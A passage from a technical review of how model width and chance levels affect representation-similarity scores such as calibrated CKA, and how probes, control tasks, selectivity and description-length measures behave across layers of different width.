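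The row for debiased CKA is hard to reconcile with the explanation that width and depth caused the trend. Debiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer pair, and its shuffled scores vary by only about 0.0014. Calibration should therefore subtract almost the same small amount from every pair of models, which cannot change their order much. Shi and colleagues used the same estimator on 187 pairs, and the correlation moved only from 0.37 to 0.36. They could not explain the difference. Until someone explains it, the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 is weak evidence against global convergence, and the correlation of 0.65 suggests that a trend remains after the chance level is removed.

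Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how close they are. Their evidence is that RBF CKA with a very narrow bandwidth of 0.1 fell to about zero after calibration. But at such bandwidths, the score depends on a few very close inputs.

They suggest that training objectives give models different distance scales but preserve the order of neighbors. If this were the only difference, a single increasing curve would convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves to 136 vision–language pairs. The best curve explained a median of about 0.1% or less of the discrepancy between the squared distances beyond what a straight line explained. The order of distances therefore also differs between the models.

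### What sets the threshold of a maximum

Shi and colleagues object to calibrating the maximum over layers. With shuffled inputs, the highest score usually comes from the layers with the largest effective dimension, because these have the highest chance level under CKA. With correctly paired inputs, the best match may be between other layers. In that case, the calibration subtracts the chance level of one layer pair from the score of another.

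This happened in BLOOMZ, a family of language models with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters. The best match with a vision model was usually near the end of the network, but the highest chance level was in the first two layers in all sizes except one. From the smallest model to the largest, the best raw score rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the threshold rose from 0.135 to 0.184. Subtracting the threshold left a score of about 0.20 throughout, which removed the upward trend. For the layer pairs that gave the best scores, the threshold stayed between 0.107 and 0.121. Subtracting those values would have preserved most of the rise.

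The table shows how CKA changed with model size in four families. For each of 17 vision models, Shi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the score and the size of the language model, and averaged the 17 correlations.

| Family | Sizes | Best pair, raw | Best pair, calibrated | Pairs calibrated before the search | Best pair, debiased CKA | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
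|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.88 | −0.38 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Calibrating the maximum reversed the trend on LLaMA-1, but the trends at layers fixed in advance stayed positive in every family. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

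The trend reverses most sharply in LLaMA-1, but BLOOMZ is the better example of a trend that disappears because of the search over layers. In LLaMA-1, the layers with the highest chance level are in the same part of the network as the best matches. From 7 to 30 billion parameters, the threshold rose by 0.033 and the best raw score by only 0.014. The trend is also negative when debiased CKA replaces raw CKA, and when each layer pair is calibrated against its own shuffled scores before the search, which Shi and colleagues had predicted would keep the trend positive. The rise in LLaMA-1's best raw score therefore seems to have been mostly a rise in the chance level, as Gröger and colleagues would expect.

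The middle and last layers of LLaMA-1 nevertheless became more similar to those of the vision models as size increased. Both results can be true if larger models match the vision models better at layers where smaller models matched poorly, but their best match does not improve. Reporting only the maximum would hide this change, and measuring only two fixed depths could hide changes at other layers.

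The account of the threshold is well supported. Shi and colleagues computed the expected chance levels from the effective dimensions of the individual models, before comparing any of the new models with one another. The measured thresholds were about 0.002 higher than expected and followed the predicted order. For Pythia, they predicted that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.03 because the raw score grew about four times as fast as the threshold.

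The evidence for positive trends at fixed layers is weaker. With three model sizes, even a perfect ordering arises by chance one time in six, so neither LLaMA-1 nor OpenLLaMA can establish a trend alone. The results also depend on preprocessing. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend of CKA above chance was 0.70 when extreme activations were capped and −1.00 when they were not.

Shi and colleagues did not reproduce the large fall reported by Gröger and colleagues either. When they pooled all 187 pairs, the correlation for CKA fell from 0.50 to 0.40, compared with 0.86 to 0.45 in the original. They did not include the largest and widest LLaMA model. A pooled correlation also mixes differences between model families with the effect of size within a family, so a single model or family can change it considerably.

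Gröger and colleagues have established that a rise in raw CKA cannot by itself support global convergence. They have not shown that global convergence is absent, because the result depends on the layers and the model family. This dispute affects neighbor overlap much less, because its chance level is the same at every layer pair and calibrating the maximum therefore hardly changes its trend. Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06 in all four families.

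### Sampled neurons and inputs

Shi and colleagues dispute how to calibrate a search over layers. Xiong and colleagues accept that calibration has exposed overconfident claims of similarity, but they object more generally that shuffling gives a score a zero point without correcting the bias from observing only some of the neurons or an unrepresentative set of inputs.

For example, Chun and colleagues' formula can give a debiased CKA of about 0.34, instead of 1, for two recordings of 50 neurons each from the same population. Shuffling the inputs does not reveal this loss, so the calibrated score is also too low.

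Xiong and colleagues raise this objection but don't test it on calibrated scores. The part about neurons matters little for language models, since researchers can record every activation in a layer, but the part about inputs still applies. Calibrating on 1,024 Wikipedia images gives the chance level for those images, but the models' similarity on medical scans or street scenes may be quite different.

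### Whether calibrated values are comparable

Subtracting the threshold τ from a score and dividing by 1 − τ expresses the score as a fraction of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If two Gaussian layers have equal effective dimensions and their CKA with unlimited data is c, their average CKA on a finite sample lies approximately a fraction c of the way from the chance level to 1. Calibration therefore approximately recovers c, apart from the small gap between the threshold and the average shuffled score. A pair of narrow layers and a pair of wide layers with the same c then get nearly the same calibrated score.

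The result is less exact when the effective dimensions differ. Let a and b be the effective dimensions of the two layers, each divided by n. For Gaussian layers with equal variances, the calibrated score is then approximately

c / (√((1 + a)(1 + b)) − √(ab)).

The denominator is 1 if a and b are equal and greater than 1 otherwise, so calibration gives too low a score for layers with different effective dimensions. With 1,024 inputs, the error is below 1% for effective dimensions of 160 and 250, and about 17% for effective dimensions of 64 and 1,024.

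The ceiling is a larger problem, because calibration divides by the distance to 1 rather than to the highest score the pair can reach. In the earlier example, where wider layers contain an exact copy of a 64-direction layer, the calibrated scores are about 0.70, 0.49 and 0.21 for wider layers with 128, 256 and 1,024 directions. A falling calibrated score could mean that two models agree less, or only that their variances have become more unequally spread.

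Dividing can also change which pair ranks higher. Suppose one pair scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.20, and another scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.38. The first is farther above its threshold (0.25 compared with 0.22), but the second ranks higher after division (0.35 compared with 0.31). On OpenLLaMA, the trend of the best CKA score was 0.18 with the rescaled score of Gröger and colleagues but −0.59 when Shi and colleagues only subtracted the average shuffled score. The case of equal effective dimensions favors dividing for a single layer pair, but it does not justify dividing when the score and the threshold come from different layers.

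Other scores often have no comparable result to justify the rescaling, and CCA has no calibrated value once the width reaches n − 1. Neighbor overlap has nearly the same threshold for every pair of representations on the same inputs, so calibration preserves the order of pairs that score above it. But a calibrated overlap of 0.3 does not mean the same degree of similarity as a calibrated CKA of 0.3, because overlap counts shared neighbors while CKA compares all inner products.

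## What extra width gives a probe

The chance level is less of a problem for probes than for similarity scores such as CKA. Researchers usually measure a probe's accuracy on held-out inputs, so a probe trained on labels unrelated to the inputs does no better than guessing, whatever the layer's width. But a wider layer gives the probe more parameters and more features to combine, and both can change its accuracy.

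### How many labelings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, multiplies each of the d activations by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts yes if the sum is positive. It has d + 1 parameters, which is 769 at width 768 and 8,193 at width 8,192. With K classes, the usual probe has K(d + 1) parameters. A probe for 45 parts of speech has 34,605 parameters at width 768 and 368,685 at width 8,192.

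Geometrically, the yes-or-no probe is a hyperplane that separates the inputs labeled yes from those labeled no. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n inputs. Cover's function-counting theorem, from 1965, gives the number of labelings that a hyperplane can separate:

2 · [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The theorem assumes that the inputs are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them.

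The proof adds the inputs one at a time. Each separable labeling of the earlier inputs stays separable with at least one label for the new input. Both labels work if some hyperplane that separates the earlier inputs also passes through the new one, because a slight shift puts the new input on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labelings for which both labels work equals the count for the earlier inputs in one dimension fewer. The total therefore grows by the same rule as Pascal's triangle, which gives the formula.

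If n ≤ d + 1, the sum includes every term, so the probe can fit all 2ⁿ labelings. At n = 2(d + 1), it can fit exactly half of them. The fraction falls sharply around this point. At width 768, the probe can fit 99.99% of all labelings of 1,400 inputs, half of those of 1,538 inputs, and 0.004% of those of 1,700.

With 2,000 training examples, a probe at width 768 can fit fewer than one in 10²⁴ of the possible labelings. At width 8,192 it can fit all of them, so it can reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels are random.

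As with CCA, this count depends on the number of directions and not on their variances, because the probe can put a large weight on a low-variance direction. Ridge regression penalizes large weights with strength κ, so a direction with variance λ counts as λ/(λ + κ) of a parameter, the same factor as in regularized CCA. With κ = 100, the layer with one variance of 1,000 and 999 variances of 1 gives the probe only about 11 effective parameters.

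### What held-out accuracy removes

Researchers often attribute the advantage of a wide layer to the probe's capacity, a word that covers several effects. Testing on new inputs removes only one of these, the ability to fit arbitrary labels. A probe that has memorized labels assigned by coin flip is still only about 50% accurate on new inputs. Memorization can still help when the test set repeats training inputs, such as the same words in new sentences, which is one reason for using control tasks.

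Overfitting, by contrast, directly lowers held-out accuracy, because a probe trained on real labels also fits some of their noise. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) derive exact errors for linear regression when the width d and the number of training examples n are both large. For a layer with equal variances, noise adds an error of d/(n − d) times the noise variance if d is below n, and n/(d − n) times if d is above n. In the second case, the regression also recovers only a share n/d of the signal. The table applies these formulas to 2,000 training examples.

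| Width | Error from noise (noise variance = 1) | Share of the signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.62 | 0% |
| 1,900 | 19 | 0% |
| 2,100 | 20 | 5% |
| 8,192 | 0.32 | 76% |

The error peaks where the width is close to the number of examples. At that width, the regression can only just fit every noisy label, and doing so takes very large weights. At much larger widths, many solutions fit perfectly, and the usual method picks the one with the smallest weights. An unregularized comparison of layers with widths 768, 2,048 and 8,192 could therefore show worse performance at the middle width for reasons unrelated to what the layers represent. A suitable penalty on the weights removes the peak.

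Extra width can also improve held-out accuracy by providing richer features. Suppose a layer has two neurons, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and the property is whether exactly one is active. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe gets at most 75% of inputs right. Adding a third neuron that computes the product xy raises this to 100%, because the property equals x + y − 2xy. The product contains no information that the first two neurons lacked, but it lets a linear probe compute the property.

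A difference in held-out accuracy between two widths therefore reflects both the harm from overfitting and the benefit of richer features. We can separate width from richness in a transformer. The feed-forward part of each block first expands its input with a linear map, often to four times the width, and then applies a nonlinear function to each value. The linear map adds width but no new features for a linear probe, which come only when the nonlinear function is applied at the same width.

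In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed both places in the last block of four vision models, as well as the block's narrower output. The table shows average accuracy over 18 image datasets.

| Model | Block output (narrower) | After expansion | After the nonlinear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
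| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 80.2% |

The expanded vectors did slightly worse than the block output, even though they are wider. At the same width, the nonlinear function raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.9 points. The wide vectors' advantage in these models therefore seems to come from richer features rather than the number of parameters.

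The same researchers also probed nine language models with only 8 to 16 training examples per class. In eight of them, probes were most accurate on a normalized vector the same width as the block output. Overfitting on the wider vectors could explain this, though the language and vision experiments also differ in their models and tasks.

### Decoding from random networks

A probe can decode a property from a layer even if the network never learned that property. Random weights followed by a nonlinear function produce many different combinations of the inputs, and a weighted sum of enough of these can approximate almost any smooth function. High probe accuracy on a wide layer may therefore show only that the layer has many features.

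Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested how wide a random network has to be for a linear probe to work as well on it as on a trained one. In their simulation, fixed cosine functions turn two hidden numbers into 256 inputs for a small network. They trained some networks to output the two numbers and left others with random weights. By a width of about 100, the probe recovered the numbers from the random networks as well as from the trained ones.

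Two smooth, noise-free numbers are easy to decode, and the result held only partly for a large vision model. The researchers drew scenes with four people and two animals and used a probe to decode the 12 position coordinates from DINOv3, at width 768. The probe explained 88% of the variance with the pretrained model and 33% with a randomly initialized one.

The penalty on the probe's weights accounted for much of this gap. The random network's features had lower variance, so the same penalty restricted its probe more. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the random network reached 66%. Researchers comparing probes should therefore tune the penalty separately for each layer. The remaining gap was largest for the animals, which were small in the images.

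### Reverse predictivity

Kutluozen and colleagues also run the regression in the other direction to distinguish a layer organized around a property from one that merely allows a probe to decode it. They measure reverse predictivity, the share of a layer's variance that a linear regression on the known factors explains. In their example, the factors are the 12 position coordinates.

If a single factor exactly determines one direction of the layer with one variance of 1,000 and 999 variances of 1, a probe can decode the factor perfectly, whichever direction it is. But reverse predictivity is 0.50 if that direction has variance 1,000 and 0.0005 if it has variance 1.

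Reverse predictivity has a ceiling that depends on the layer's eigenvalues. A linear function of r factors can vary in at most r directions, and no r directions contain more variance than the r largest principal components. The ceiling is therefore the share of variance in those components,

(λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / Σλ.

With 12 factors and equal variances, the ceiling on reverse predictivity is 0.016 at width 768 and 0.0015 at width 8,192. Raw reverse predictivity is therefore unsuitable for comparing widths, so the researchers divide it by the ceiling.

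Their related measure, spectral concentration, takes the r largest principal components, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each component's variance that is linear in the factors. It measures how well the factors account for the layer's main directions, regardless of how much variance those directions originally carried.

In the simulation, a probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly from all three networks of width 1,024, but reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a trained one, and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay. Weight decay pushed the numbers into the largest directions, where small weights are enough to recover them.

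Pretrained vision models fell between these cases. In one of the two drawing styles, the 12 coordinates explained 21% of the variance in DINOv3, which is 35% of the ceiling, compared with 5% of the ceiling for random weights. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labeled attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28–36% of their ceilings, compared with 7–11% for the random networks. Pretraining had therefore organized the layers partly around these factors, but most of the layers' variance reflected something else.

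The probe's explained variance rose from 0.855 for the smallest DINOv3 model tested (width 384) to 0.914 for the largest (width 1,024), while raw reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Positions may account for a smaller share of the larger model's variance, as the researchers conclude, but a lower ceiling could also produce the fall in reverse predictivity. On the celebrity photographs, for example, CLIP had a higher raw value than one of the DINOv3 representations (0.192 versus 0.170), but each reached 28% of its ceiling.

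Some problems remain after dividing by the ceiling. On two simpler image datasets, probes decoded the factors better from the pretrained models than from the random ones, but the pretrained models had lower raw reverse predictivity. The random networks had participation ratios of 3.8 or less, so a few factors could explain much of their variance. The result also depended on how the researchers encoded the factors as numbers. A network may also use a factor that explains little of its variance, so a low score does not mean the factor is unimportant.

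### The best number of directions

If extra directions bring both noise and useful features, there should be a best number to give the probe. Njaradi and colleagues model this choice in two stages. They find the principal components of a layer from unlabeled inputs and keep the first m, then fit a linear regression on those components to a separate set of labeled examples. In their model, one direction has more variance than the others, and the property the probe predicts depends partly on that direction.

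The best m depends on how much data each stage has:

- With few unlabeled inputs, the principal components are unreliable and it is best to keep all directions. If the strong direction has twice the variance of the others, the components contain almost no information about it until the number of unlabeled inputs exceeds the width.
- With many unlabeled inputs but few labeled ones, a few components are best, because the probe can't estimate many weights well.
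- With many labeled examples, the probe can estimate all the weights, and discarding directions only loses information.

This affects comparisons between widths. Suppose the strong direction has ten times the variance of the others and unlabeled data are unlimited. Half of the ideal weights' squared length lies along that direction, and the noise variance is a quarter of the weights' total squared length. With 2,000 labeled examples, the formulas give these prediction errors, in multiples of the noise variance.

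| Width | All directions | Strongest direction only |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

An unregularized probe works best with all directions in the narrow layer but not in the wide one. Choosing the best number of directions for each layer cuts the difference between them from 2.7 to 1.4. In this example, keeping all directions is worthwhile only with more than about 1.5 labeled examples per direction, or about 1,152 examples at width 768 and 12,288 at width 8,192. Reducing both layers to the same number of principal components would equalize their widths but could still favor one of them.

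Njaradi and colleagues tested the pattern on Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They used the training step as a stand-in for the amount of unlabeled data. At each checkpoint, they reduced the final layer's activations to m principal components and trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of movie reviews.

With 2,000 labeled reviews, later checkpoints did best with fewer components (m). With larger labeled sets, accuracy rose steadily with m. Choosing m by validation accuracy consistently matched or beat using the full layer. The results were similar on nine language datasets and for models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Corrupting some training labels lowered the best m, as the theory predicts for noisier data.

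With only about 100 labeled reviews, however, the best m was high again. The researchers attribute this to a weak relation between sentiment and the directions of greatest variance. If the first few components contain little information about the property, keeping only those removes most of what the probe needs. So a small labeled set is not enough reason to assume that a few components will suffice.

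### Rankings of sentence embeddings

The problem of width came up years earlier in research on sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compared two trained encoders, InferSent and SkipThought, with encoders whose weights were random. The random encoders all started from pretrained word vectors of 300 values. The simplest multiplied each word vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 values and then pooled the results over the sentence.

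The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on these embeddings for three tasks: identifying the type of a question, identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, and detecting whether two neighboring words have changed places.

| Encoder | Width | Question type | Word content | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 300 | 81.5% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Random projection | 4,096 | 88.8% | 97.1% | 49.8% |
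| Random recurrent network | 4,096 | 87.9% | 92.4% | 62.9% |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 90.8% | 93.5% | 57.3% |
| SkipThought | 4,800 | 88.4% | 79.9% | 69.4% |

InferSent appears to have learned a lot about question types when compared with the 300-value average, but it beats a random projection of its own width by only two points, and it does worse than that projection at word content. The random projection stays at chance on swapped words because it ignores word order, which extra width cannot supply. Over ten standard tasks, InferSent averaged 1.7 points better than the best random encoder and SkipThought averaged 0.4 points worse, although SkipThought used older word vectors.

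Wieting and Kiela varied the width of random encoders from 512 to 24,576. Performance rose on most tasks, but on a few it seemed to fall at the largest widths, probably because of overfitting. They recommend comparing every trained encoder with a random one of the same width.

In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) found that accuracy rises with width at a diminishing rate, even for plain averages of word vectors. At equal width, two of the trained encoders they tested had little or no advantage over such averages. They recommend comparing embeddings of equal or similar size and using a small neural network as well as a linear classifier, because the ranking of encoders may depend on the classifier. Rescaling the embeddings before training the classifier also changed how some encoders ranked.

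Width can also affect scores that do not use a probe. *When is an Embedding Model More Promising than Another?* (2024) proposes an information-based score for ranking embedding models without labeled tasks. Dividing the score by the embedding's width made it correlate much better with benchmark performance.

An equal-width comparison matters when a researcher wants to credit a difference in results to the training method. A user choosing between two available encoders may reasonably prefer the wider one if it gives better results.

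### Predicting brain activity

Neuroscientists use a similar method to judge whether an artificial network is a good model of the visual cortex. They show the same images to the network and to an animal or person, then fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded brain responses from the network's activations. The network's score is how accurately the regression predicts responses to new images.

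Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks with a higher effective dimension tended to be better models of visual cortex, for both monkey recordings and human brain scans. This surprised them because a popular view holds that good models of vision should compress images into few dimensions. Networks with a higher effective dimension were also better at learning new categories of images.

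This correlation has two possible explanations. The visual cortex may represent images in many dimensions, so that the better-scoring networks really resemble it more closely. Or a network with many strong directions may give the regression more features to choose from, some of which predict the recordings even if the network organizes them differently from the brain. Testing on new images does not distinguish between these explanations, because the regression can predict new responses well in both cases.

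The finding is compatible with the benefit of compression that Njaradi and colleagues describe. In their model, compressing to a few components helps when labeled data are scarce and the strongest directions contain most of what the probe needs. Predicting many neurons with different preferences may require many directions, and the regression is easier when the network's representation has substantial variance along all of them.

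Limiting the number of neurons a regression can use can test how much a score depends on having many features to choose from. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) does this with sparse regression, which gives most neurons a weight of zero. Two networks can make identical predictions of brain responses even if one needs only a single neuron and the other needs a combination of many. Trained networks were generally easier to distinguish from random ones when the regression could use only a few neurons.

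## Controls for probes of different width

A linear probe can fit more labelings in a wide layer, and it can decode many properties from one even when the features are random. High accuracy may therefore come from the probe rather than from what the network has learned. Researchers have tried to separate these two sources of accuracy by measuring how well the probe memorizes, how many examples it needs or how complex it has to be, but all of these measurements can also change with width.

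### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes an arbitrary task to learn alongside the real one. For part-of-speech tagging, they built this control task in two steps:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with probabilities that match how often the tags occur in the data.
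2. Replace the real tag of every word with its random tag, in the training sentences and the test sentences alike.

If "walk" is randomly assigned the adjective tag, it keeps that tag in every sentence. The tag has nothing to do with grammar, but a probe that can recognize "walk" from its activations can learn the tag in training and apply it to new sentences. If the labels were shuffled across individual inputs instead, the probe would have no word-to-tag rule to apply to new sentences. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

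Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model with activations of width 1,024. They compared linear probes to small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
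| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real tags could therefore come from memorizing words.

Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% versus 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut to predict the part of speech.

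### Selectivity in a wider layer

The same shortcut makes selectivity hard to compare across widths. Suppose a layer gives each of 10,000 equally common words its own random vector, which is the same in every sentence. We assign each word a random yes-or-no label and fit a linear probe by least squares. At width d, the expected accuracy is approximately

Φ(√(d / (10,000 − d))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 61% at width 768 and 98% at width 8,192. If both layers reach 97% on a real yes-or-no task, the narrow layer has a selectivity of 36 points and the wide one of −1. In real text, a few hundred words account for much of every sentence, so a narrow layer can memorize the words that matter most and the gap would be smaller.

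A wide layer gets this low selectivity only if it preserves word identity, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, showed this by running the same control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They compared prompting with two ordinary probes. For prompting, they trained a short prefix of vectors to make the model itself output the tag.

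| Method | Real tags, trained model | Random tags, trained model | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Small neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 7.7% |

If control accuracy measured only the probe's ability to memorize, it would be the same for the trained model and the one with random weights. On the real tags with random weights, prompting barely beat always guessing the most common tag (13.1% versus 12.6%), while the ordinary probes reached 39% and 48%. This suggests that prompting learns less on its own than the ordinary probes do. Selectivity on the trained model would imply the opposite, since prompting scores lowest there, at 19.8 points. Both models have the same width, so the experiment does not measure the effect of width directly.

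When comparing widths, it is safer to test the probe on words that never occurred in its training data. Memorizing training words then doesn't help at any width, and there is no control accuracy to subtract.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be bad at memorizing. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R,

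I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

which is the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the property. A probe's expected loss on new inputs is never below H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest one. On this view, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse.

They also point out that a lookup table solves the control task almost perfectly, so maximizing selectivity favors probes that are poor at learning words, even though knowing words is part of knowing a language. The control task also removes ambiguity, because it gives a word like "love" the same label whether it is used as a noun or a verb.

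Mutual information avoids the problem of width, but it cannot rank layers either. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and a layer that gives every word in every sentence a different vector loses none. A trained layer of width 384, a random layer of width 4,096 and the original text can therefore all contain the same information about parts of speech. Researchers comparing layers usually want to know how easy the information is to extract, but Pimentel and colleagues leave ease of extraction for others to define.

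They compared multilingual BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on context, with fastText vectors, which depend only on the word. In theory BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, but their estimate for part-of-speech tagging was higher for BERT in only five of 11 languages. They attribute the results where BERT's estimate was lower to limited training data. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), the error in such a comparison is the difference between how far each probe falls short of the best possible one. Comparisons between widths are prone to this error, because a probe on a wide layer may need more data to come equally close.

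### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Their online code works as follows:

1. Divide the labeled data into blocks of increasing size. Voita and Titov end the blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to 100% of the data.
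2. Send the labels of the first block without a probe. With K classes, each label costs log₂ K bits.
3. Sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
4. Send the next block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all labels have been sent. The total number of bits is the codelength.

For example, take 800 yes-or-no labels and two layers, A and B.

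| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 200 × 0.3 = 60 bits | 200 × 0.7 = 140 bits |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 400 × 0.2 = 80 bits | 400 × 0.2 = 80 bits |
| Total | | 290 bits | 410 bits |

With 400 training labels, the probes predict equally well, so a standard comparison would show no difference. Layer B has a longer code because its probe needed more examples to reach that performance. Some studies instead report a compression ratio, but they don't all define it the same way. Voita and Titov divide the length of a code without a probe by the codelength, while *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the inverse.

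The code has no term for the number of parameters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that the code's length depends on the learning algorithm, not on a complexity penalty. Making the probe wider therefore does not lengthen the code if the probe learns as quickly as before.

Extra noise can, however, increase the number of labeled examples needed for learning. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with means 6 apart along one coordinate, the best linear classifier is 99.9% accurate at both width 10 and width 1,000. But a classifier that estimates the class averages from labeled examples and assigns each input to the nearer one needs about six examples to reach 99% accuracy at width 10, and about 170 at width 1,000. If the 990 added coordinates had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, it would need hardly more examples than at width 10. So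 the number of extra examples this classifier needs at larger widths depends on how much variance the added directions have.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which does count the bits needed to send the probe's weights, at limited precision. The two codes gave similar results on ELMo. The table shows the online codelengths in thousands of bits. Layer 0 contains word vectors without context.

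| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but the code for them is much longer. The code was longer for the random tags in all ten probe designs tested, while accuracy was higher on them in eight. The designs varied the probe's size but used the same ELMo vectors, so they don't show whether codelengths are stable across layers of different width.

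Codelength also ranks ELMo's layers differently than selectivity does. The real tags have a shorter code in layer 1, but layer 2 is more selective. This may be because random tags are much harder to learn from layer 2, as their control codelengths show. Codelength on the real task is shortest for the layer from which a probe learns the tags fastest, even if the probe learns them by recognizing words.

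### Rankings that change with the amount of data

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's loss on new inputs against the number of labeled examples. Ordinary probing measures one point on this curve, while the online codelength approximates the area under it up to the size of the dataset. If the curves of two layers cross, the size of the dataset can change how either score ranks them.

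One of their examples compares two representations of very different width. The first has width 1 and contains a noisy copy of the label that is correct, say, 90% of the time. The second contains 1,000 random bits, and the label depends on whether a fixed subset of them has an odd or even number of ones. The narrow representation gives 90% accuracy immediately but never improves. A suitable algorithm can learn to predict the label exactly from the wide representation after slightly more than 1,000 examples, but does poorly with far fewer.

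They also found such crossings in real data. They trained probes to recognize handwritten digits from raw pixels, from the last hidden layer of a network trained on other images, and from the compressed code inside an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images.

| Representation | Loss, 60 examples | Loss, 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
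| Pretrained network | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |

The autoencoder was best with 60 examples and worst with 31,936. The ranking by codelength also changed with the number of examples. For part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 examples and the longest with 474,838.

Whitney and colleagues therefore fix a target loss ε and propose two measures of what it takes to reach it. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that brings the expected loss down to ε, as in the last column. The surplus description length adds up the loss above ε over all training-set sizes,

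Σ max(0, loss after i examples − ε).

Neither depends on the size of the dataset, as long as the dataset is large enough to reach the target. A smaller dataset gives a lower bound, which is more informative than a premature ranking.

The choice of ε can still change the ranking. With a target of 0.75 instead of 0.1, the autoencoder would need at most 60 examples and the pretrained network more than 60. Neither experiment isolates width, but in the example with two Gaussian classes, the wider layer needs nearly 30 times as many examples to reach 99% accuracy, although both layers allow 99.9%. Showing the whole learning curve is therefore better for comparisons across widths. A gap that closes as examples are added arises because one probe needs more examples to learn, while a gap that remains with plenty of data suggests a difference in what the probe can extract.

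### Accuracy and complexity

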